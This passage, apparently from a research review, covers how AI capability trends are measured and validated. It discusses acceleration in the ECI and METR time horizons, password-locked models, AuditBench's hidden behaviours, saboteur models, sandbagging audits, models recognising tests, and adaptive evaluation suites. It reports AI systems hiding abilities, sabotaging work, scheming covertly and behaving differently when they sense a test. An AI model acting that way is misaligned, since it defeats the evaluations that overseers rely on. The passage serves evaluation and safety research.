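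The analysts judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date and measured its errors on models released in the next six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. This method, called expanding-window validation, penalises a curve that fits past data well only because it is flexible.

They applied it to four measures:

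| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Acceleration |
| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Acceleration |
| An index built from several mathematics tests | Acceleration |
| An index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks | No acceleration, with a straight line fitting best |

Across the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the analysts could not establish a precise growth rate. The conclusions held when they prepared the data in four different ways, one of which filled in the days between releases so that a busier release schedule would not look like faster progress.

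WeirdML may be an exception because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The analysts also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. With so little earlier data, the test would often miss a real change, so the result is weak evidence that none occurred.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

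Expanding windows are closer to a real-time test than a single fit is, but they do not show that anyone would have detected the break. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024, two months after the fitted break. The winning curve also needs a line for reasoning models, which nobody could have drawn before September. The study reports prediction errors rather than alarms, so it provides neither a detection time nor a false-alarm rate.

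### METR's doubling times

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work independently, expresses progress as the time its measured time horizon takes to double. METR (2026) published new estimates in January after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The result depends heavily on where the series starts:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth at the newer figure |
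|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The newer figure for the whole period still uses the old estimates for the three earliest models. The three rows cover overlapping data, and the full series includes the fast years, so the first and last rows do not compare the pace before 2024 with the pace after it. A later start date also leaves fewer models. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the new estimate since 2023, but none for the one since 2024. Trying several start dates and quoting the fastest result can make noise look like an acceleration. Epoch AI, which let a program choose the date, found a smaller change in METR's earlier data, a 40% speed-up from October 2024.

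The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth when it changed its tasks, although it was mostly retesting the same models. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes most of the differences to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Someone who didn't know the tasks had changed could have mistaken the shorter doubling time for faster progress.

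Task lengths are also least certain for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes, so the upper limit is more than two doublings above the lower one.

Similar growth on other tasks makes it less likely that METR's own tasks are unusual. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons were doubling every two to six months on scientific questions, mathematics contests and programming. These are again fields where answers are easy to check.

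### Whether capability has a unit

Saying that progress has sped up means assuming that equal distances on the capability scale are equal amounts of progress. Test results can show fairly reliably that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Suppose four successive models have capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Squaring these numbers to get 1, 4, 9 and 16 keeps the models in the same order but makes progress appear to accelerate, while taking their square roots makes it appear to slow down.

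The ECI gets its unit from the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same S-curve, differing only in position and steepness. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the data would determine little more than the order of the models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-curve, so the fit alone does not show which shape is right.

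METR's scale uses a real unit, a minute of human work, but whether progress appears to speed up still depends on whether we count minutes or doublings. In METR's new estimates, the horizon rose by 56 minutes in the two years from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 93 minutes in the four months from o3 to GPT-5. Progress measured in minutes speeds up even when the doubling time is constant, while progress measured in doublings speeds up only when the doubling time shortens.

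The ECI and METR's time horizon are closely related, though people often cite them as two separate pieces of evidence for the 2024 acceleration. Epoch AI estimated that five ECI points were worth about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, the ECI slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year correspond to doubling times of about 7 and 4 months. The agreement between the two measures could reflect a real change or a flaw they share.

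A shared flaw is possible because test designers respond to the models they have. As models improve, designers add longer tasks with more steps, and success on these can rise faster than success on the steps themselves. METR's suite joins very short software actions to jobs that take hours. To see the effect, imagine a test in which half the items are single steps and half are jobs of ten such steps. Each year, the odds of success on a step improve by the same factor, about 1.65:

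| Year | Success on one step | Success on a ten-step job | Average on the test | Gain since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 25% | |
| 1 | 62% | 0.9% | 32% | 6.5 points |
| 2 | 73% | 4.4% | 39% | 7.2 points |
| 3 | 82% | 13% | 48% | 8.8 points |
| 4 | 88% | 28% | 58% | 10.5 points |
| 5 | 92% | 45% | 69% | 10.8 points |

The yearly gain grows by two-thirds even though the pace of improvement per step has not changed. A fit like the ECI's can partly correct for this by giving each benchmark its own slope, provided enough models have been tested on both the old and the new benchmarks. It can't correct for a change in the subjects the benchmarks cover. If most new benchmarks test programming and mathematics, a model that is especially good at those subjects will appear to have gained more general capability than it has.

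Epoch AI treats the ECI scale as linear, saying that absolute values and slopes mean nothing by themselves but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. This restates the assumption in dispute. Checks on the index by Epoch AI's researchers provide better evidence. When they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the index 100 times, the average yearly gain stayed close to 0.55 units. They also compared benchmarks that developers report in their publicity with those they do not. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

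These checks make it less likely that a few unusual benchmarks, or developers training for the test, produced the whole trend. They do not test the bend directly, because the average slope could stay the same even if the bend disappeared. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits a shared flaw, since its tasks stay the same from model to model. It also fits Epoch AI's explanation that recent training neglected such tasks. There are too few data to decide between the two.

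A direct check would repeat the search for a bend using only benchmarks that existed before 2024 and still separate the best models, or using curves of a different shape. Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by predicting a concrete event, such as the date when a model first completes half of a fixed list of jobs. The choice of scale still affects the forecast, but people can check whether it came true without choosing a scale.

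### What sequential testing would add

Anyone monitoring progress will run the detector repeatedly, which also raises the chance of a false alarm, and a better scale would not fix this. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run monthly, would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the runs were independent. The runs share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests sequential testing as one possible improvement. Factories have long used such methods to detect when a machine starts to drift.

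One common version keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. Suppose the tester wants to know if the ECI frontier has moved from a pace of 8.3 points a year to 15.5. After each quarter, the tester divides the likelihood of the latest gain at the faster pace by its likelihood at the slower pace, and multiplies the score by the result. If quarterly gains vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a gain of 5 points multiplies the score by 1.8, and a quarter with no gain multiplies it by 0.43. Whenever the score drops below 1, the tester resets it to 1, because the change could begin at any time.

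The alarm goes off when the total reaches a line chosen in advance. If the model of the quarterly gains is right, a line at 20 means that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 quarters, however often the tester has looked before. The price is a slower response to real changes:

| Alarm line | Average wait for a false alarm | Average delay at current noise | Average delay at half the noise |
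|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | At least 15 months | 19 months | 5 months |
| 20 | At least 5 years | 35 months | 9 months |

The current noise is the variation in quarterly gains in Epoch AI's table between April 2024 and December 2025. The delays are approximate, and their calculation assumes that quarters are independent. Weak quarters often follow strong ones, so a method that accounts for this pattern could detect a change somewhat sooner.

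Over those same quarters, the total would have risen to 6.9 by the end of 2024, fallen to 3.0 after a quarter with no new record, and peaked at 8.0 in mid-2025. It would have crossed the lower line, triggering an alarm, about nine months after the fitted bend, but would not have reached the higher line by the end of 2025. This test is generous because it uses later scores and assumes that the tester already knew both the old and new pace.

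## Tests on models whose hidden abilities are known

Trend lines and forecasts depend on accurate scores, and poor elicitation can make a model score below its actual ability. A report that a model "cannot do X" is therefore weak evidence until the testers have shown that their method finds X in a model known to have it.

Researchers check AI evaluations by planting a capability in a model, hiding it, and seeing whether testers can find it. Chemists check an instrument in a similar way, by measuring a reference sample whose composition they know. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), a preprint about people who check automated work, describes older versions of the idea. Software engineers plant faults in a program to see how many their tests catch, and reactor operators requalify on simulated emergencies.

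The preprint combines hits and false alarms in a sensitivity index:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose one team of testers finds 90% of planted abilities but wrongly reports one in 40% of the models without any. Another team finds 70% and wrongly reports one in 5%. The first team has a d′ of 1.5 and the second has a d′ of 2.2, so the second is better at distinguishing models with a planted ability from those without, although it misses more planted abilities. The models without a planted ability are the negative cases, like the blocked training runs that Howe used to test alarms.

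### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a good answer if the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answer if it didn't. The resulting models could write competent programs with the password but performed like the weaker model without it. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password. Because they knew how well the models did with the password, they could measure how much of the ability each method recovered.

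In their terms, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability.

Most of the experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters. The results depended on what the testers had to work with:

| What the testers had | How much of the hidden ability they recovered |
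|---|---|
| A few good answers to programming or mathematics problems | Nearly all, and often most of it from a single answer |
| Good explanations of errors in code | Much of it, but clearly less than the password did |
| Correct answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions | Most of it, after a few hundred examples |
| Answers from a weaker model | Often well short of the full ability, however many examples they used |
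| No good answers, but a way to check the model's own | Most of it on programming and code explanations, less on mathematics |

One worked answer is too little to teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the skill it recovered. When testers need hundreds of examples, it is harder to rule out that the training taught the skill. Snell and colleagues could not tell whether their fine-tuning revealed an ability or helped to create it. Testers can check by giving the same training to a control model that never had the ability. If the control improves as much, the method is teaching the skill, and a positive result is not evidence of what the original model could do.

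Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password, but training on subjects that weren't locked did little to unlock them. Testers therefore can't assume that training on a harmless substitute will bring out a dangerous skill.

The poor results with a weaker model's answers matter most for frontier systems, because good demonstrations may not exist for tasks that no person or earlier model can do well. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude before testing it for dangerous abilities, which weakens the conclusion that it lacked them.

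If testers can recognise a good answer but not produce one, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems per round, a checker picked the best 64 answers, and the researchers trained the model on those before the next round. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. On mathematics, the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at the subject, so there were few correct answers to train on. A model locked into producing random text did not recover at all.

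Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why naturally hidden abilities may be harder to find than those locked with a password. A password is a simple rule, whereas real models may fail to show an ability for complicated reasons that depend on the context. The researchers had also trained the models to be good at the hidden task, which may have left the ability close to the surface, and the weak answers still gave reinforcement learning a starting point. Locking by fine-tuning may also be shallow. In a toy task with 18-million-parameter models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked by fine-tuning, though the amount was still small.

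Researchers still test new elicitation methods on locked models, as in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). But testers cannot learn from success on these models when to stop trying on a real one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that testers should put in as much effort as a motivated bad actor would, but adds that further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear point at which they have done enough.

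### How weak an ability a test can find

A trial with one strong planted ability shows only that the test finds strong abilities. To learn where it starts to fail, researchers can plant the ability at several strengths. In this hypothetical example, a test has 50 tasks, the model gets one attempt at each, and testers report the ability if it solves at least three. A model without the ability solves 1% of tasks by luck. The last column assumes weaker elicitation, which brings out only a quarter of the model's true success rate:

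| True success rate per task | Chance of detection, full elicitation | Chance of detection, weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Over 99.9% | 89% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 46% |
| 8% | 77% | 8% |
| 4% | 32% | 1.4% |
| No ability (1% by luck) | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Both columns have the same false-alarm rate, so a trial on ordinary models alone could not show which method was better. With weak elicitation, the test cannot distinguish a 4% success rate from no ability.

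The table also shows that a negative result is stronger evidence when elicitation is full. Suppose a tester initially gives a new model a 30% chance of having the ability at the 20% level. If the test finds nothing, that chance falls below 0.1% with full elicitation but only to 19% with weak elicitation. Two laboratories could therefore report the same "not capable" result on the same 50 tasks, with much stronger evidence in one case than in the other.

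The figures assume that tasks are independent. In a real trial, researchers would have to estimate the detection rates from a limited number of models with planted abilities. To support a claim that a test finds at least 90% of abilities of a given strength, they would need 29 detections out of 29, using models that differ enough to count as separate cases.

### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of planted cases among these studies, though they are behaviours rather than abilities. The researchers trained 56 models on 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four versions of each behaviour by teaching it through either example conversations or documents that described it, then using one of two methods to train the model not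 to admit to it.

An investigating agent, itself a language model, questions each target and ends with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if another language model judges that any guess is right. The team gave the agent 13 different sets of tools and ran it 16 times per target with each, or 896 runs per set. Every set included ordinary chat:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
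|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the model's reply, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
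| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers. Without the helper, the same techniques added nothing, partly because the agent rarely used them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. Some tools were misleading. Models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating these confessions.

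Tools that inspect a model's internal activity helped with some targets. In one version of a model biased against AI regulation, an investigating agent using ordinary chat found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 8 when it also had a tool that breaks the model's activity into recognisable topics, because the tool turned up topics related to regulation that the agent could then ask about.

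How the researchers trained the target model affected the success rate as much as the choice of tool did. The average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Testing only the easiest group would have greatly overstated how well several tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group best resembles future frontier models. They add that even their hard cases may be easier than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning can leave clear traces inside a model.

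AuditBench is only indirectly relevant to capabilities, because a tendency to flatter appears in ordinary conversation, while the ability to exploit a software flaw appears only when someone sets a task that needs it. Its findings about testing probably still apply, including the advice to plant cases in several ways and to judge the whole investigation instead of each tool by itself. AuditBench also doesn't measure how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because all 56 models have one and an agent can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty.

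In a smaller trial at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign ones. Working with an automated agent, the auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and its notes on individual transcripts usually flagged the sabotage, but averaging hid the evidence. An average capability score could hide rare successes at a dangerous task in the same way.

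The result is encouraging, but the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, and there were so few cases that the true miss rate could be as high as 63% and the false-alarm rate as high as 78%. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, testers could not reliably tell deliberately underperforming models from ordinary ones. According to the study, ten models and one testing team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

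### When a model recognises the test

A model that did worse whenever it recognised a test would be much like a locked model, with the normal signs of real use as its password. Testers would see weaker performance than users would.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the size of such a gap as

evaluation differential = *P*_T − *P*_D

where *P*_T is the average result under test-like conditions and *P*_D the average in ordinary use. In their example, a test finds scheming (covertly working against instructions) in 5% of cases, and the developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false.

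They also prove that an average over mixed conditions cannot reveal a gap between performance in tests and in real use. One model might always succeed in tests and never in use, while another succeeds half the time in both. If half the trials resemble tests and half resemble real use, both models average 50%. More trials with the same mix won't distinguish the models, so testers have to compare the two conditions directly.

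If a model completes a task in a capability test without cheating, it can do the task at least under those conditions, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is more ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or may have it but not have shown it.

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that explicit reasoning about being in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% of cases between an early and a late version of one OpenAI model. Covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed such reasoning from a model's working, and fell when they inserted it. This is good evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, at least in tests of honesty and obedience.

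A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found internal signs of recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of real conversations. That work did not measure whether the model solved fewer problems when these signs were present.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared tests with real use at OpenAI. The researchers asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to sort records of that model's work into tests and real conversations. The copies labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. They relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. This measures whether a model can spot a test when asked, not whether it does so while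 working. In the capability tests, the researchers found no written reasoning about being in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended).

The evidence that recognition lowers capability scores is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 35 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, complied with harmful requests. Average compliance was 18.0% with the original wording, 13.2% when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. If both descriptions make models more cautious, recognition of a test can't fully explain the change in behaviour. Only one of 15 correlations between the study's measures was statistically significant, so no single recognition score can be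 used to estimate how far a result is off.

More realistic tests are the obvious remedy. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. By their measures, rates of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The method also produced forecasts of misbehaviour that the team could check after release. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as before, but they were more accurate for most of the types whose rates changed substantially. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

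Recycled conversations are less suitable for finding new abilities, because they contain requests people made to an older model. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work if a model's abilities changed abruptly. The UK AI Security Institute describes a related difficulty in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that probably nobody has yet given these models, so the task alone may reveal that it is a test.

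Planted cases could help here too. Researchers could hide the same ability in several models, run the test once in its usual form and once in a realistic setting, and compare the detection rates. As a step in this direction, Treutlein and colleagues suggest training saboteur models that detect artificial transcripts and checking whether the audit still catches them.

### Present abilities and future ones

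Trials with planted capabilities measure how well a test detects an ability that a model already has. Because researchers have to produce an ability before they can hide it, these trials cannot show that a test gives warning before an ability exists, and they leave out breaks in capability for which no test exists. Greenblatt and colleagues, for example, hid programming and mathematics skills that their models already had and that existing tests already covered.

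A sensitive test can still warn of a stronger version of the same ability. In the table of detection rates, full elicitation finds an ability about nine times out of ten once the model's success rate reaches 10%. Weak elicitation doesn't do as well until the success rate reaches 40%. If the odds of success doubled every three months, full elicitation would detect the ability almost eight months earlier. That lead is useful if the harm begins only when the model succeeds often, but there is no lead if the ability goes from absent to strong between one model and the next.

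## Sandboxes and test suites that change with the model

Trials with planted abilities measure how sensitive a test is, but they can't keep it from becoming too easy or add tasks its designers never thought of. An adaptive evaluation is meant to do both by choosing or writing new tasks in response to a model's results. Lun Wang called for roughly this kind of test in an essay.

### How the loop works

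A typical adaptive evaluation repeats four steps. A generator, usually a language model, proposes a task, and the model under test attempts it in a sandbox. A judge, which may be a program or another language model, scores the record of the attempt. The scores help determine what the generator proposes next.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a version for text tasks that a model answers in one reply. The generator starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round it receives a random sample of the archive and writes code for a new family of tasks, including the instructions and the scoring rule. It checks how easily the model solves them, adjusts the difficulty, and discards proposals that are too similar to existing tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both generator and subject, 5,000 rounds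 produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

Human reviewers checked the system's work to validate it, and considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic judge's agreement with them had an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. F1 combines the proportion of the judge's "correct" verdicts that the reviewers agreed with and the proportion of the reviewers' "correct" verdicts that the judge agreed with. The judge was slightly too lenient, and it agreed less with the reviewers on tasks they rated very difficult, where a new ability would probably show first.

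The review shows that the generator writes sensible tasks, but it doesn't show that the generator would find an important new ability early. The findings also depend on which model generates the tasks. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new ones, many of them more abstract. A developer who upgrades the generator and the tested model together could therefore mistake the effect of more inventive tasks for an increase in the tested model's capability.

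Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) applies a similar loop to behaviour. A researcher describes a scenario, and an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools. If one approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. But it found that current models are not very good at inventing scenarios and strategies from scratch, so Petri still relies on people to think of what might go wrong.

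Bloom, a companion tool, takes a description of one behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs. To validate it, Anthropic compared ordinary Claude models with copies instructed to show one of ten quirks. Bloom distinguished the copies from the ordinary models on nine of the quirks. On the tenth, self-promotion, a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the copy. The trial is useful because the answers were known, but instructed behaviours are probably easier to find than hidden abilities.

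Generating tasks for agents is harder because each new task needs its own way to check the result. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes CUA-SEE, a system that generates tasks for agents that operate desktop programs. It starts from OSWorld, a benchmark whose tasks, by the team's count, use less than 20% of the features in its core programs. To find the limit of one agent's ability, CUA-SEE proposes a harder task after a clear success and an easier one after a clear failure. One model writes the checks for each task, and another works out what a correct result looks like without seeing those checks. The two models then review each other's work. The finished checks agreed with people's judgements 84.0% of the time.

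An older approach chooses from a fixed pool of questions. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, applies the S-curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to single questions and adds a chance *c* of guessing right. A model answers a question correctly with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, and *b* and *a* are the question's difficulty and slope. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) estimates the three question values from models that have all answered every question. A program can then give a new model the questions that reveal the most about its ability.

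If guessing never works and *a* is 1, the information from one answer is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of a correct answer. That is 0.25 for a question the model has a 50% chance of getting right and about 0.05 for one it has a 95% chance of getting right, so one well-matched question gives about as much information as five easy ones. Once a model has passed the hardest question in the pool, the program has no useful questions left to choose. Generated tasks don't have this ceiling, but nobody knows how difficult a new task is until several models have tried it.

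### A measure that moves with the model

Suppose a model scores 50% on version 1 of a test suite. The designers then make version 2 one logit harder, which means that any given model's odds of success fall by a factor of about 2.7. The model's successor scores 50% on version 2. The headline score has not changed, but on version 1 the successor would score

1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 73%

Keeping some of version 1's tasks unchanged in version 2 would reveal the gain. These unchanged tasks are anchor items.

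CUA-SEE is a real example of the opposite case. The same agents attempted successive versions of the suite, and their average score fell from 60.6 to 47.5 over four rounds. Because the agents had not changed, the fall shows that the tasks had become harder, as the researchers intended. Someone who saw only the scores might think the agents had got worse. The rankings also changed, with Seed-2.1-Pro beating Qwen-3.7-Plus 78.0 to 73.0 on the original tasks but losing 44.6 to 46.1 in the fourth round.

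Wang and colleagues require each new task to keep a "lineage anchor", meaning the central demand of the task it came from. The values, targets and scale can all change, so a lineage anchor does not hold difficulty constant as an unchanged task does. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses "anchor" differently, for a subset of questions that helps diagnose bias between model families, and distinguishes it from anchors that keep a measurement scale steady as a test changes.

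Anchors also wear out. In this example, each new model is one logit better than the last, and the designers always adjust the newest version so that the newest model scores 50%. The last column shows what happens if the pace doubles after the third model:

| Model | Score on the newest version | Score on the original anchors, steady pace | Score on the original anchors, doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
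| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| 4 | 50% | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | 50% | 98% | 99.8% |

Scores on the newest version don't reveal that the pace has doubled, and scores on the original anchors differ by only about 3 points. Anchors from the version written for the third model would show the change much more clearly, because the fourth model would score 73% on them at the old pace and 88% at the new one. Each version therefore needs to share tasks with both the previous version and the original.

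If answers are independent, testers need about 66 anchors for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 73% (one logit) at the usual 5% significance level. Errors accumulate when versions are linked in a chain. With 66 anchors per link, the standard error of a one-logit gain is about 0.37 logits for one link and 0.74 after four.

An anchor that stays the same for years may leak into training data, which would raise the score without any gain in ability. Looking at each anchor separately can help catch this. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) points out that a gain of 2 percentage points could come from a small improvement on every question, a large improvement on a few, or a mixture of gains and losses. A jump on a few anchors would be a reason to check for a leak before announcing a new ability. Testers could also write new tasks of the same measured difficulty and see whether the model does equally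 well on them.

Another way to connect two versions of a benchmark is to run the same models on both. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends this when designers revise a benchmark, with paired tasks where possible. This is easier with AI than with people, because a model can take every version of a test. But the old model has to remain available under the old conditions. When Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) repeated a small study on a larger scale in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, the service they used no longer let them set how random Claude Sonnet 5's answers were, so they had to use the default.

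Changing a test's setting can change its scores even when its purpose stays the same. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made scenarios more realistic so that fewer models would recognise them as tests. On Claude models, the median rate of recognition fell by 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, the developers concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later, among routine material, and some models missed them. Comparing the two versions' scores alone would have made these models look better behaved.

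More realism does not always have this effect. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tools and program code. A measure of how hard the audits were to tell from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on the coding tasks did not change significantly. Testers can't assume which result a change will have, so they need to run some models under both versions.

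### Errors in the judge

A judge's mistakes can look like a change in capability, especially when tasks get harder. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones. A model that solves 10% of the tasks gets a reported score of 23%. The suite then moves on to harder tasks, on which the judge still accepts 95% of correct answers but now accepts 25% of wrong ones. If the next model also solves 10% of these, its reported score is 32%. A tester could take the 9-point gain as a sign that progress is speeding up, when it comes entirely from the judge accepting more wrong answers.

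Testers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates:

true score = (reported score − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

where *h* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *f* is the share of wrong ones. In the example, this gives (0.32 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25), or 10%. The rates have to come from tasks of the same difficulty. Otherwise the correction fails for the same reason as the judge did.

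Different judges can also give very different results. For Bloom, Anthropic compared 11 judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. For the first version of Petri, Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family, and averaged results from five auditors and five judges to limit the effect. Updating a judge can also change the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes such an update as a change in the instrument, not in the standard. Re-scoring old transcripts with the new judge would show how much of a change in scores is due to the update.

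Adeniji and colleagues tested automatic labels on agent records by planting faults. They gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value in 15% of calls. They knew both the returned and correct values, so they could check whether the labels described what happened. In one case, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 instead and got the right final answer, without mentioning the fault or calling the calculator again. The automatic label recorded no verification because it counted only repeated calls. Depending on the model, agents silently corrected between 10% and 85% of the faults whose effect the researchers could determine. Agreement between the verification labels and human reviewers was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

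Limits set by the harness can distort results just as much. In a pilot with 30 problems, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 20 and ran out of permitted steps on the other 10. Its score is 67% if testers count the unfinished runs as failures and 100% if they leave them out. A harness with a higher limit could therefore make the same model appear suddenly more capable. CUA-SEE is more careful and records runs that reach the limit as incomplete, separately from clear failures.

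### How to test whether an adaptive suite can warn

Valid tasks and an accurate judge are necessary for a warning but do not show that the suite can give one. A full trial would also need to measure lead time and false alarms. Existing work covers some of the steps:

| Step | Closest existing work | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replay old models in release order | Back-tests of trends and scaling forecasts | An inference from other methods |
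| Include planted capabilities | Bloom's test on ten planted quirks | Detection of present behaviours, not future abilities |
| Include models with no gain | CUA-SEE's repeated tests of the same agents | Evidence that raw scores move without a gain |
| Measure the judge's errors | Human checks of the systems described above | Direct evidence, mostly from easier tasks or small samples |
| Compare with a fixed suite on the same budget | Item response theory's measure of information | An inference about precision, not lead time |

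In a replay, testers would run the suite on archived models one at a time. After each model, the suite would have to output a forecast of which abilities will appear next and by when, before it is run on the successor. The generator and judge would also have to date from that period. A generator trained in 2026 may have been trained on text about what the models of 2025 could do, and could write tasks that nobody would have thought of in 2024. The papers on Automated Capability Discovery and Bloom report no trial of this kind.

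Lu and colleagues ran GPT-4o's 1,330 tasks unchanged on a second model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. This allowed a direct comparison, much like one with anchors, but the second model was weaker than the first. A warning would require using the suite to find tasks that the weaker model almost solves and correctly forecasting that a stronger one would solve them.

Nobody should tell the generator what the planted capabilities are. The negative cases could include the same model under two names, or a model with a new writing style but no new abilities. Any gain the suite reports for either would be a false alarm. A harder case would be a model that improves at the old pace while the suite's tasks, judge and harness all change.

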